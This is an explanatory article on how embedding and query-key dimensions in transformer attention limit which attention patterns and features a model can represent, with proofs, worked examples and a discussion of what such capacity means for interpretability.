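# Embedding dimension in attention models: what it lets them represent, and whether more of it makes their internals easier to interpret

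## The vector sizes inside an attention layer, and what capacity means

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, numbers or other symbols) and mixes information between them through an operation called attention. Most large language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers whose length the designers fix before training. This length is the embedding dimension, d, which papers on language models also call the hidden size, model dimension or width. Attention compares shorter vectors, called queries and keys, whose length d_k is the key dimension or head size.

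These lengths affect the resources a model needs to run, limit what it can compute, and may affect how easily people can work out what the trained model does internally. Researchers ask how short the vectors can be before the model fails at a task, and whether adding dimensions beyond that point helps training produce a model whose internal workings people can understand. Both questions depend on the arithmetic of an attention layer.

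### One head, step by step

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, and the core of its attention formula is still in use. An attention layer contains one or more heads, and each head runs the same computation with its own weights.

Each token starts as a vector of length d, which the model looks up in a learned table. The model adds a second vector of the same length that encodes the token's position. For a sequence of n tokens, the sums form a matrix X with n rows and d columns.

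An attention head multiplies each token's vector, of length d, by three learned matrices. W_Q and W_K, each d × d_k, produce a query and a key of length d_k, and W_V produces a value. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (Chedid, 2026) describes the query as specifying the information sought at one position, the key as identifying a candidate source, and the value as the information that source supplies.

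For every pair of tokens, the head takes the dot product of one token's query with the other's key and divides it by √d_k. In matrix form, the scores are QKᵀ/√d_k. The division compensates for dot products tending to grow with d_k, the number of entries in each query and key. If those entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance d_k. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores give the next step, the softmax, very small gradients, which leaves little signal for training.

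The next step is the softmax, which raises e to each score and divides by the row's total, so that each row becomes positive weights summing to one. This table of weights is called the attention pattern. The head then adds up the value vectors in proportion to the weights, the output matrix maps the sum back to length d, and the layer adds the result to the token's own vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) emphasise in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that the queries and keys, which determine which tokens information moves from, are separable from the value and output matrices, which determine what information moves.

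Models that generate text also apply a causal mask. Before the softmax, the head sets the score of every later token to minus infinity, so its weight becomes zero. The first token can then draw only on itself, and only the last can draw on the whole sequence. Adding layers does not change this, because no layer passes information from a later token to an earlier one. If a masked model must give a single answer that depends on all the tokens, the answer has to come from the last position, so the last row of the attention pattern is the natural one to inspect.

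### Three tokens and a rank of one

A small example shows what d_k restricts. Take three tokens A, B and C with embeddings (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1), so that d = 3, and a head with d_k = 1. Each query and key is then a single number. Let W_Q give the queries 1, 2 and −1, and let W_K give the keys 2, 0 and 1. The scores are the products:

| | key of A: 2 | key of B: 0 | key of C: 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
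| query of A: 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| query of B: 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| query of C: −1 | −2 | 0 | −1 |

For the last token, C, the softmax turns −2, 0 and −1 into weights of about 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24, so C draws mostly on B.

Now double every query and halve every key. The queries become 2, 4 and −2, the keys become 1, 0 and 0.5, and the table of scores does not change at all. The reason is that the unscaled scores equal X W_Q W_Kᵀ Xᵀ, so the two matrices matter only through their product W_Q W_Kᵀ, which in this example is the table itself. The freedom goes well beyond doubling and halving. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) gives a short proof that any invertible change of basis for the queries, with the matching inverse change for the keys, leaves scores and weights as they were. (Models with rotary position embeddings, which encode position by rotating queries and keys, allow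 fewer such changes, but rescaling still works.)

Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, rescaled heads in this way in trained text classifiers, checked that predictions stayed the same, and ranked the heads again by gradient size, a common measure of importance. Across 66 audits, the median overlap between the top three heads before and after rescaling was one in three. Because a measurement on W_Q or W_K alone can change while the model's function stays the same, it is a less reliable guide to what the model does than a measurement on their product.

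The rank of the product W_Q W_Kᵀ, which is the number of independent directions it can use when comparing tokens, is also limited. In the table, every row is a multiple of (2, 0, 1), so the rank is one. In general, the product is a d × d matrix with rank at most d_k. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) notes that when d_k is smaller than d, the product cannot equal every d × d matrix, whatever W_Q and W_K are.

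In the example, the key of C, at 1, lies between the other two. A positive query always scores A highest and a negative query always scores B highest, so with these keys no query makes C the top choice, and C cannot attend mainly to itself. Different keys could put C on top, but another token would then have the same problem, because among any three numbers, one lies between the other two or equals one of them. No head with d_k = 1 can therefore make all three tokens attend mainly to themselves. A head with d_k = 2 can do so if, for example, the three keys are arrows of length one in a plane, 120° apart, and the queries are the same arrows. Each token then scores 1 with itself and −½ with each of the others, before scaling.

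### Heads, and how designers choose their size

Most transformers run many heads in parallel, usually sized by the rule d_k = d/h, where h is the number of heads. Vaswani and colleagues used d = 512 and eight heads, so d_k = 64. The rule keeps the number of weights in the layer the same however many heads there are. In *Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models*, Bhojanapalli, Yun and colleagues (2020) call it a de facto standard but object that each added head makes all the heads smaller and lowers the limit on rank.

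*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's language model GPT-3, lists d = 12,288 and 96 heads of d_k = 128 for the largest version. The product W_Q W_Kᵀ of one head is therefore a matrix of about 151 million entries whose rank is at most 128, about one per cent of the maximum for a matrix of that size. A head with d_k = d could have full rank.

The same paper lists seven smaller versions, and six of the eight sizes follow the d/h rule exactly. From the smallest to the largest, d grows sixteenfold, from 768 to 12,288, while d_k only doubles, from 64 to 128, because most of the added width went into more heads rather than bigger ones. In a small model with a single head, the d/h rule means that increasing d also increases d_k. "Increasing the embedding dimension" can therefore change the attention computation in different ways, and a result about one kind of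 change may not apply to the other. The total key dimension, D_K, is the number of heads times d_k, and it equals d under the d/h rule.

### Three questions inside one word

The claim that a larger dimension gives a model more capacity is ambiguous. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), distinguishes seven quantities called capacity. For the sizes of an attention layer, three questions matter most, and they can have different answers for the same model.

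In one sense, capacity is the set of attention patterns (tables of weights) that at least one setting of W_Q and W_K can produce for a given d_k. The limit on rank excludes even some simple patterns. With d_k = 1, for example, no setting of the two matrices makes each of three tokens attend mostly to itself.

Capacity can also mean storage, or how many properties of the input, or relations between items, fit into vectors of length d in a form that later computation can use. In the three-token example, three dimensions held the three tokens with perfect separation, but the head still failed because its comparison was too narrow, and more room in the vectors does not make up for that.

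*From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2026) observes that much past work uses handcrafted weights or complexity arguments to establish what transformers can express, but little of it investigates whether training can learn such solutions. Training may fail to find a solution that a transformer can express, even when the task is trivial. In *Lost in Backpropagation*, Godey and Artzi (2026) built an artificial language in which every sequence is one repeated symbol. They prove that, with hand-picked weights, a transformer with a hidden size of only 2 can bring its error arbitrarily close to zero for any number of symbols. They then trained a transformer with a hidden size of 576 on vocabularies from 1,024 to 131,072 symbols. Learning got harder as the vocabulary grew, until no learning rate they tried led to proper convergence. A model trained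 with 16,384 symbols repeated its starting symbol correctly, but one trained with 131,072 produced a jumble, even though each symbol had appeared about 300 times in training.

Their explanation involves dimension through its effect on training. The error signal has one component per vocabulary symbol, and it has to pass through a layer of width d on its way back into the network. Godey and Artzi measured that this removes 95 to 99 per cent of the signal's magnitude in released models, including GPT-2 and Llama 3. A dimension can be large enough to represent a solution but too small for training to reach it.

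Whether a model learns a task also depends on the training procedure. *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (2026) studies a shallow transformer that can recognise a simple formal language, and proves that a natural training recipe (one update to the attention weights, then training of the output layer) fails for some target symbols. Training only one of the two layers fails too. A proof that suitable weights exist at some dimension therefore establishes only representational capacity. Training can fail even when such weights exist, so a failed run does not prove that they are missing.

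### Features that share dimensions

In the common working picture, a model stores a property of its input, called a feature, as a direction in its vector space. One such feature might be "this text is in French". If features 1 and 2 have directions w₁ and w₂ and are present to degrees f₁ and f₂, the vector is f₁w₁ + f₂w₂. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) cite the example of word vectors, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen". They consider this picture well supported for much of what networks represent, but not trivial.

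A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold more than d features if their directions overlap. For example, three arrows of length 1 in a plane, 120° apart, can each stand for a feature that is either absent or present to a positive degree. The dot product of any two arrows is −½. Suppose only the first feature is present, at strength 1. Reading the vector along the three arrows gives 1, −½ and −½. The two unwanted readings are interference, which is error in one feature's reading caused by another feature whose direction overlaps with it. In this case, a simple nonlinear step, replacing negative numbers with zero, removes the interference completely, so two dimensions carry three features without loss.

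The scheme fails when features occur together. If the first two are present at strength 1, each is read as ½. If all three are present at strength 1, the arrows cancel and the vector is zero. Shi and colleagues point out in their version of this example that no method can then distinguish the input from one with no features. How well the scheme works therefore depends on how often features occur together. If each is present independently one time in a hundred, only about one in a hundred of the inputs with any feature present has more than one.

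Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions. Elhage and colleagues showed that training produces it, at least in very small networks. They trained a network to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them. When the features were usually present, the network stored only the two most important, at right angles to each other. It stored more of them, in overlapping directions, when they were rarely present.

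Superposition suggests that wider models should be easier to interpret, provided the number of things to store stays fixed as d grows. With more dimensions, those things would overlap and interfere less, so their directions would be cleaner and easier to find. But assuming a fixed number is questionable, because the number of neurons usually grows with d. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues estimated that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the earlier layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the token's vector has dimensions. Designers usually give each layer four neurons per embedding dimension, so widening the model doesn't change that ratio.

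A neuron can be hard to interpret even when features don't overlap. If two features lie along perpendicular coordinate axes, rotating both directions by 45° in their plane makes each of the two coordinates respond to both features, but the directions are still perpendicular and no information is lost.

### What "interpretable" commits one to

A representation is interpretable to the extent that a person can correctly state what it stands for and how the rest of the model uses it. Studies support such statements with evidence that varies widely in strength.

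Researchers can make three increasingly strong claims about the vectors inside a model that receives two numbers and outputs the larger. The weakest is that a probe, a simple classifier or regression fitted to the vectors, can recover each number. A stronger claim is that the model uses a particular mechanism, which researchers check against its behaviour. For example, the vectors might lie along a line in numerical order, with the model picking whichever lies further along. If so, that rule should predict the model's answers, including its mistakes. An orderly arrangement that mirrors the task in this way is called a latent structure. The strongest claim is that changing the vectors changes the answer as the mechanism predicts. If researchers move one vector along the line and change nothing else, the answer should flip at the point where that vector passes the other.

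The order matters because evidence for a weaker claim does not establish a stronger one. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with refusal, when a language model declines a request. If a probe on some layer predicts refusals, then refusal is decodable from that layer, but the layer may not compute it, since something in earlier layers could influence both the layer and the outcome. Similarly, a mechanism that matches the model's behaviour may not be the one the model uses, because two different mechanisms can agree on every input tested. Only changing the model's internals can distinguish them, and even then the result is shown only for the conditions tested.

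Interventions need controls, too. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested attention heads in three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. In one of them, Qwen, disabling five heads damaged its arithmetic on clock times, and restoring the leading head's activity on the prompt repaired 82 per cent of the damage. Task information could also be read from the heads. To test whether the leading head carried the operation "add", Quirke copied its activity from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. This raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.21, but copying from a prompt that asked for the same computation as the target raised it by 1.34. The head was carrying something broad about the context, and without the control the experiment would have seemed to show that it transferred addition. The full test covered about eight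 of the fifteen combinations of model and task, and no head in them produced a clean transfer.

*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in work on models' explanations of their own decisions. A direction could be recovered almost perfectly from the activations, but in the main analysis every test of whether the models causally used it failed its control. An intervention is therefore evidence for a mechanism when it produces the specific change the mechanism predicts and comparable interventions do not.

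### Enough dimensions, and more than enough

The minimal sufficient dimension for a task is the smallest dimension at which trained models reach full or near-full performance. Anything beyond it is excess dimension. The minimal sufficient dimension can be well above the smallest dimension at which suitable weights exist, because training may not find those weights.

Bhalla, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Higher Embedding Dimension Creates a Stronger World Model for a Simple Sorting Task*, asked whether extra dimensions that don't improve the score might still encourage structured representations. Test scores are not enough to tell, because models with the minimum dimension and models with far more can both do the task. There are theoretical reasons to expect either result. With more dimensions, features have less need to overlap, which should make the model easier to interpret. But more dimensions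 also allow more sets of weights that solve the task, including disorganized ones, and an ordinary training objective rewards correct outputs regardless of how the model is organized inside. Finding out whether training uses the spare dimensions to build latent structure therefore requires examining the models' internals.

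## Proofs about the query and key dimension: which attention patterns a head can produce

In the three-token example, a head with d_k = 1 was too narrow to produce a simple pattern. Bhojanapalli and colleagues proved a general theorem about this limit, which later work calls the low-rank bottleneck. Consider a single head with d_k = d that processes n tokens. If d is at least n and the token vectors are linearly independent (no vector is a weighted sum of the others), some W_Q and W_K produce exactly any given attention pattern with positive weights. If d is smaller than n, there are token vectors and patterns for which no W_Q and W_K produce the pattern.

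### Building any pattern from its logarithm

The proof of the first half constructs the weights in two steps, the first of which removes the embeddings from the problem. Because the rows of X are linearly independent, X has a right inverse, the d × n matrix R = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹, so XR is the identity. (Bhojanapalli and colleagues write tokens as columns, so they use a left inverse.) The weights are W_Q = RA and W_K = RB, where A and B can be any n × d_k matrices. The unscaled scores X W_Q W_Kᵀ Xᵀ then reduce to ABᵀ, which can equal any n × n matrix when d_k is at least n.

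The second step sets the table ABᵀ to √d_k · log P, where P is the desired pattern and log applies to each entry. Dividing by √d_k leaves log P, and the softmax turns this back into P because each row of P already sums to one. For example, a row of weights (0.75, 0.25) comes from scores of about −0.29 and −1.39 after the division.

A counterexample with d = 1 and two tokens, whose embeddings are 1 and 0, proves the second half. The second token's query is zero whatever W_Q is, so it gives both tokens the same score and a weight of ½ each, and can never produce weights of 0.75 and 0.25.

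This failure comes from the embedding rather than from the comparison. With d = 2 and d_k = 1, a head can produce every positive pattern on two linearly independent tokens. Adding a constant to a row of scores doesn't change the softmax, so the head only has to match log P up to one constant per row. Choosing those constants to make the last column zero leaves a table of rank at most n − 1, so d_k = n − 1 is always enough for linearly independent tokens. It is also necessary for most patterns, because row constants can lower the rank of a full-rank table by only one. The theorem changes d and d_k together, but the two requirements are separate. The tokens can be linearly independent only if d is at least n, and the comparison can produce most patterns only if d_k is at least n − 1.

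Bhojanapalli and colleagues recommend setting the head size to the sequence length n, regardless of the number of heads. The usual rule instead divides the embedding dimension d by the number of heads h, so the head size falls below n when there are more than d/n heads. The large version of BERT, an early Google language model, has d = 1,024 and trained mostly on sequences of 128 tokens, which puts the limit at eight heads. They report that its accuracy declines beyond that number.

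Both halves of the theorem are weak as accounts of what trained models can do. The positive half lets the weights depend on the sequence, but a trained head has to use the same weights on every sequence. The negative half shows that one low-rank head cannot produce every pattern, but Amsel, Yehudai and Bruna (2025) object in *Quality over Quantity in Attention Layers* that this implies nothing about what a layer of many such heads can compute.

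### Why 128 dimensions can serve thousands of tokens

GPT-3's heads have d_k = 128 and a context of 2,048 tokens, so on a full context each head can exactly produce only a tiny fraction of the possible attention patterns. This limit matters less in practice because trained heads tend to concentrate on a few tokens. *On the Expressive Power of Self-Attention Matrices* (Likhosherstov, Choromanski and Weller, 2021) points to this sparsity in DistilBERT, a small language model, and proves that a head can approximate sparse patterns with a dimension that grows only as log n, where n is the number of tokens.

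With a query and key dimension of only two, a head can make each token attend almost entirely to a single token. Suppose eight keys are spaced 45° apart around a circle of radius 1, and each token's query points in the same direction as its own key. If the queries are long enough that each token scores 20 with itself after the division by √d_k, it scores 20 · cos 45° ≈ 14.1 with each of its two neighbours and zero or less with the other five. Its weight on itself is then about 1/(1 + 2e^(−5.86)), or 0.994. The table of scores has rank 2, but because the softmax exponentiates the scores, the table of weights is almost the identity, which has rank 8.

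Nothing in this construction stops at eight tokens, since every point on a circle sticks out in its own direction. But the neighbours get closer as the number of tokens grows, and the head needs a larger scale to tell them apart. Keeping the weight at 0.994 requires a scale of about 5.86/(1 − cos(360°/n)), which roughly quadruples each time n doubles:

| Tokens on the circle | Scale needed for a weight of 0.994 |
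|---|---|
| 8 | 20 |
| 16 | 77 |
| 32 | 305 |
| 128 | about 4,860 |
| 2,048 | about 1.24 million |

With 2,048 tokens, the two highest scores differ by about five parts in a million, which is too small for the common 16-bit number formats to resolve. Two dimensions are therefore unusable in practice at this length, even though they are enough in theory.

A construction in *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (Adler, 2025) shows that extra dimensions make the large scale unnecessary. Each token has a key of d_k random entries, each +1 or −1, and its query is a copy of the key it should find. The dot product of a matching pair is d_k. For any other pair, the terms mostly cancel, and the dot product is typically about √d_k in size. The chance that a wrong pair's dot product comes near d_k falls exponentially with d_k, while the number of pairs grows only as n². A d_k proportional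 to log n is therefore enough to keep the dot products of all wrong pairs well below those of the matching pairs.

For d_k = 128, after the usual division by √d_k, the matching score is 11.3 and the others scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 1. With 2,048 tokens, the target token gets a weight of about 0.96. The head would need a scale of about 825,000 to reach the same weight on the circle. With 32,000 tokens, the weight in 128 dimensions falls to about 0.61, but doubling the length of the query vectors raises it above 0.999. A head of ordinary size therefore has more than enough dimensions to attend to one target per token in a long context.

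Likhosherstov and colleagues prove a more general result that allows up to k targets in each row and column, with unequal weights. They keep W_Q and W_K fixed and change only the input X to produce each pattern, whereas Bhojanapalli and colleagues choose W_Q and W_K for a given X. This is closer to how a trained head works, though it assumes that earlier layers can supply whatever input the pattern requires. The proof compresses the table of desired scores, which may have rank n, using random projections, which nearly preserve dot products.

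The guarantee has large constants. For 512 tokens with one target each, the formula gives about 3,400 dimensions if every unwanted weight must be at most 15 per cent of the wanted one. In simulation, the algorithm met the same requirement with 300. Across twelve settings and lengths from 512 to 3,072 tokens, the dimension it needed did follow a logarithmic curve, well below the formula's values.

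This sense of "approximate" also does not guarantee that the target gets most of the attention. Even with a limit of 15 per cent on each of 511 unwanted weights, their total can exceed the target's weight. If the scores in that simulation exactly matched the construction, the target would get only about 5 per cent of the attention. To guarantee that it gets most of the weight, the tolerance has to shrink roughly as 1/n. Their bound then grows as the cube of log n, which is still far slower than n. The random-key construction shows that a dimension that grows as log n is enough when there is only one target.

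### Attending to several tokens at once

A head needs a larger query and key dimension to pick out more tokens together. To divide its attention evenly among a set of tokens and ignore the rest, it needs a query that scores all their keys equally and above every other key. Such a query exists only if the keys in the set are the corners of a face of the smallest convex shape containing all the keys. When the keys lie on a circle, this shape is a polygon, whose faces are its corners and edges. A token can therefore attend to one key or evenly to two adjacent keys, but not evenly to two non-adjacent keys while ignoring the rest.

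Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2023), in *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers*, turn this into a task called q-sparse averaging. Each token carries a vector and a list of q positions, and the head must output, for each token, the average of the vectors at its listed positions. They show that a single head can do this for any lists if d_k equals the length of the vectors plus a term of order q. Their construction uses cyclic polytopes, shapes in which every set of q corners forms a face. With limited numerical precision, their construction needs order q · log n dimensions instead.

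They also prove that a much smaller head cannot do q-sparse averaging. The proof uses communication complexity, the study of how many bits two parties must exchange to compute something together. Alice and Bob each hold a string of q bits and want to know whether both have a 1 in the same place. Any deterministic procedure for this needs at least q bits of communication. For each of her bits, Alice puts one of two positions in the last token's list, depending on whether the bit is 0 or 1. Bob sets the vectors to be averaged, here single numbers, so that a listed position holds +1 if both strings have a 1 at the corresponding bit and −1 otherwise. The average is then −1 exactly when the strings share no 1. If a small head could compute this average, Alice would only have to send Bob the last token's query, which is d_k numbers of p bits each. So d_k · p must be at least of order q.

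This bound applies to one head. Several heads can easily split the task, since each of q small heads can look up one position on the list and contribute that position's vector divided by q. Thus q-sparse averaging requires enough total key dimension, but how the designer divides it among heads matters little.

### Many small heads in place of one large one

Amsel and colleagues found a simple task for which that isn't true. The input is a set of n candidate points and one query point, all on the unit sphere in d dimensions, and the output is the candidate nearest to the query. They compare this to semantic search, which aims to find the database entry that best matches a request.

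One head with d_k = d can find the nearest point to a query point among any number of candidates, if all the points are unit vectors. The squared distance between two unit vectors is 2 minus twice their dot product, so the nearest candidate is the one with the largest dot product with the query point. Setting W_Q W_Kᵀ to a large multiple of the identity makes the attention scores proportional to these dot products, and the softmax then puts nearly all its weight on the nearest candidate. If the value and output matrices pass vectors through unchanged, the head outputs approximately that candidate.

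Amsel and colleagues proved lower bounds on the number of heads of rank r (d_k = r) that a single layer needs for the task, even with only two candidates at right angles to each other. To get its error below ε, the layer needs roughly (d/r)^(1/ε) heads, up to constants, where the error is the expected squared distance from the right answer. Always outputting the average of the two candidates gives an error of ½. For a fixed ε, the bound is a polynomial in d/r, but its degree can be high. At ε = 0.05, the informal formula gives (d/r)^20.

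If ε must be below about 1/d, the required number of heads becomes exponential, exceeding a constant times 2^(d − (r + 1) · log₂(2d/r)). For d = 64, the power of two is 2⁵⁰ for heads of rank 1, 2²⁸ for rank 8 and 2¹³ for rank 16. At rank 32 the exponent is negative, so the bound doesn't rule out replacing one full-rank head with a few heads of half the rank.

Other versions of the task close that gap. *On the Benefits of Rank in Attention Layers* (2024), an earlier version of the work, adds a fixed bonus to each candidate and scales up the candidates, which amounts to demanding higher accuracy. Even heads with 99 per cent of the full rank then fail when d is large enough, unless their number or the size of their output weights is exponential. The 2025 paper gets an exponential bound at a constant error, with the same exception for exponentially large output weights, by combining about 2d²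 biased nearest-neighbour functions into one target. That target is much less natural than plain nearest-neighbour search.

The bounds apply to standard attention and to any other head that computes its weights as a function of the query point and an r-dimensional projection of the candidates. This includes heads that use rotary position embeddings or learned scoring networks. The bounds hold because each head reduces every candidate to r numbers before comparing them, and no later computation in the head can recover the information that the projection removed.

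The proof measures how much the projection removes. With two candidates x₁ and x₂, the answer depends only on the sign of x · y, where x = x₁ − x₂ and y is the query, so the task is to approximate that sign. Functions on a sphere can be written as sums of spherical harmonics, which play the role that sines and cosines of rising frequency play on a circle. Because the task treats all directions alike, the target's content is spread evenly over all the harmonics of a given frequency, and much of it is at high frequencies. A head of rank r depends on only r directions of x, so it has no overlap with most of these harmonics. Any part of the target that no head overlaps with remains as error.

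Slides from a talk by the same three researchers, *Benefits of Rank in Attention Layers*, show that one head of rank r reaches at most (r + ℓ choose ℓ) dimensions of the space of harmonics at frequency ℓ. For d = 64 and r = 8, that is 165 of 45,696 dimensions at frequency 3, so covering them all would take at least 277 heads. At frequency 5, one head reaches at most 1,287 of about 10.4 million dimensions, so covering them all would take more than 8,000 heads. For heads of rank 1 and a fixed error, Amsel and colleagues also show that a polynomial number of random heads is enough. The upper and lower bounds are therefore both polynomial, but their degrees are far apart.

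Sanford and colleagues' result also applies to many heads, but it limits a different quantity. In their triple-matching task, the tokens are whole numbers, and the model must determine for each one whether it and two others in the sequence sum to a multiple of some M. One layer can do this only if h · d_k · p, the number of heads times the key dimension times the bits of precision, is at least of order n/log log n. Halving the head size and doubling the number of heads leaves this product unchanged. In nearest-neighbour search, by contrast, making the heads smaller can require so many more of them that their total number of parameters far exceeds that of the full-rank head.

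The pair version of the matching task needs only d_k = 3 at any length. The construction places the numbers on a circle, as in the eight-token example. The score of two tokens is then proportional to cos(2π(x_i + x_j)/M), which peaks exactly when they match. When nothing matches, the head can attend to a blank token.

### Tasks that need more heads rather than larger ones

These results do not make a single wide head the best choice in general. *The Effect of Attention Head Count on Transformer Approximation* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies tasks in which a one-layer model must retrieve D separate quantities from the sequence and combine them. Its example is the sum of the largest and smallest of n numbers, where D = 2. With D heads, a per-head dimension of 2 is enough, and the number of parameters needed for a given accuracy ε does not grow rapidly with sequence length.

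With fewer than D heads, a single head has to handle several quantities at once, and it mixes them in one weighted average. The feed-forward network after the attention layer then has to separate them, which takes at least (1/ε)^k parameters, where k grows in proportion to the sequence length n. For two quantities, a sequence of 1,000 tokens and one head of dimension 2, k is 61. Raising the head's dimension to 64 lowers k to about 2.8. The problem disappears completely only when the head is wide enough to pass on the entire sequence, which takes a dimension of at least n times that of one input token.

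Tesfaye et al. (2026), in *Two (narrow) Heads Are Better than (an Arbitrarily Wide) One*, report that one head is enough for a task defined by directed graphs if the graph has no cycles. If the graph has cycles, a single head fails at any width, but two narrow heads can do the task. In their experiments, gradient-based training reliably found the two-head solutions. Adler reaches a similar conclusion about storage. When many relations share compressed embeddings, splitting a fixed total key dimension among more heads reduces interference between the relations.

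Larger heads suit tasks that compare embeddings along every direction at once, because they allow W_Q W_Kᵀ to have a higher rank, while more heads suit tasks that need several unrelated lookups. Under the d/h rule, making heads larger means having fewer of them for a given embedding dimension d. *Customizing the Inductive Biases of Softmax Attention using Structured Matrices* (2025) explores avoiding this trade-off by replacing W_Q W_Kᵀ with structured matrices that have full rank but are efficient to compute with.

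### A second layer, and the conjecture about long inputs

The nearest-neighbour bounds hold for one attention layer. Amsel and colleagues show that with a second layer, even rank-1 heads can find the nearer of two candidates, by a method they call majority voting. A rank-1 head with a random direction compares the points along that direction only. Its probability of picking the nearer candidate is slightly above one half, by order 1/√d, but the majority choice of many such heads is almost always right.

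The votes are hard to count because the next layer receives only the sum of the heads' outputs. Amsel and colleagues therefore add two coordinates to every vector. One holds a label, +1 for the first candidate and −1 for the second, and the other is blank. In the first layer, each head contributes the label of the candidate it selected, and the layer writes the total into the query point's blank coordinate. The second layer looks up the candidate whose label has the same sign as the total. This needs on the order of d³/ε² heads, which is large but polynomial.

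Adding labels changes the architecture slightly, since transformers normally add position information to the token vectors rather than attaching it as extra coordinates. The more serious limitation is that counting votes among n candidates seems to require a model whose size grows at least in proportion to n, whereas the full-rank head works for any n without modification. Amsel and colleagues conjecture that no transformer of fixed size and weights whose heads have rank below d can approximate the nearest-neighbour function for all n, however many layers it has. A proof would show that low rank limits the whole model and that depth cannot make up for it. The conjecture remains open, and Sanford and colleagues leave open a similar one about triple matching in deep models.

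The two solutions would look very different to someone examining the weights. In the full-rank head, W_Q W_Kᵀ is a multiple of the identity, so it is easy to see that the head compares whole vectors. In the voting model, each head is right only slightly more than half the time, and the nearest-neighbour search appears only in the sum of the heads' outputs. A larger d_k can therefore make a readable solution available, although the proofs don't establish which solution training would find.

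### When the exponential is missing

In the eight-token example, the exponential turned scores of rank 2 into a pattern of nearly full rank. A recent result about kernel attention shows how much this step matters. Kernel attention, which includes many "linear attention" models, replaces the exponential of the score with a dot product between r features computed from the query and r features computed from the key. The model can then summarise the whole sequence once instead of comparing every pair of tokens, which saves a lot of computation on long inputs.

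In *Three Tokens Force Exponential Feature Rank in Nonnegative Kernel Attention*, Opazo (2026) examines how many features a head needs for a simple comparison. Each token is a string of m bits, and the overlap of two tokens is the number of places where both have a 1. Every token must output its smallest overlap with any token in the sequence, itself included. A single feature is enough for sequences of up to two tokens, but with three tokens, one head with nonnegative weights needs a number of features that grows exponentially in m and is at least 32,768 at m = 168. Softmax attention solves the same three-token task with m-dimensional queries and keys.

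The proof considers a query x, a good key y with overlap 0 and a worse key z with overlap 3, and compares the inputs (x, y, y), (x, z, z) and (x, y, z). The correct answers are 0, 3 and 0. The head computes a weighted average for each input, and the numerators for the first two add up to exactly twice the numerator for the third, whatever values the tokens carry. All three outputs can be within ½ of the correct answers only if y gets more than twice the weight of z. Repeating the argument along a chain of keys with rising overlap doubles the ratio at every step, so the weights must differ by a factor exponential in m. With a suitable set of queries and keys, the table of weights is then close to an identity matrix of exponential size, which requires a comparable number of features.

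For any fixed number of heads h, Opazo proves an exponential lower bound on the total number of features at length h + 2. The bound assumes one layer and a linear readout. With exact arithmetic and an unrestricted decoder, one feature is enough at any length, because a single real number can encode the entire sequence. Such an encoding is unrealistic, but it shows that the bound depends on the decoder as well as the attention layer.

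### Training and typical data

Lower bounds of this kind also apply to trained models, since training can't find weights that don't exist. The constructions are a less reliable guide to what training will find. The general construction for arbitrary patterns fits its weights to one sequence, and the circle construction needs a scale that training would have to reach from small initial weights. Still, Amsel and colleagues report that full-rank, one-layer models trained on a close variant of their task learn nearly the same solution as the one in the proof.

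The assumptions about data matter more for language models. Sanford and colleagues require correct answers on every possible input, and they doubt that language contains many problems as hard as unrestricted triple matching. A subject, verb and object usually appear close together, and a model can link two of them before adding the third. If two of the three matching numbers are always adjacent, two layers with d_k = 3 are enough.

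Amsel and colleagues instead average over inputs, but their proof depends on those inputs being spread evenly in all directions. If the candidates all lie in an r-dimensional subspace, one head of rank r can compare them perfectly and the lower bound no longer applies. Text probably falls between these two cases. *Efficient Low Rank Attention for Long-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) measured the queries and keys that two released models, Qwen2.5-7B and a long-context version of Llama 3 8B, computed on Wikipedia text. In both models, a few directions accounted for most of the magnitude of the queries and keys, so the heads made little use of most of their dimensions on this text. However, these measurements combine many heads and inputs, so they could hide a few heads that need every dimension, or directions that matter only on rare inputs.

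## Proofs about the embedding dimension: how many features and relations fit

A space with d = 768 dimensions contains at most 768 mutually perpendicular directions, but a language model's vocabulary alone may have 50,000 tokens. Most proofs about the embedding dimension therefore concern directions that are only nearly perpendicular, and what information a model can still recover from them.

### How many nearly perpendicular directions fit

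The overlap of two vectors of length 1 is the size of their dot product, which is 0 if they are perpendicular and 1 if they lie along the same line. In high dimensions, random vectors overlap very little. Suppose each of m vectors has d entries, each randomly +1/√d or −1/√d. The terms of a dot product mostly cancel, leaving an overlap of about 1/√d, or 0.036 for d = 768. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) gives a standard proof that the overlap of any one pair exceeds μ with probability at most 2e^(−dμ²/2). There are about m²/2 pairs, so if m is at most e^(dμ²/4), some choice of signs ensures that no overlap exceeds μ.

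This number grows exponentially with d, but small overlaps require wide vectors. With d = 768, the formula guarantees about 32 million directions if overlaps of up to 0.3 are allowed, but only about 2,200 at 0.2. At 0.1 it guarantees six, far fewer than the 768 coordinate axes. With GPT-3's d of 12,288, it guarantees about 22 trillion at 0.1. The formula depends on d and μ only through dμ², so quadrupling d halves the overlap for the same number of directions.

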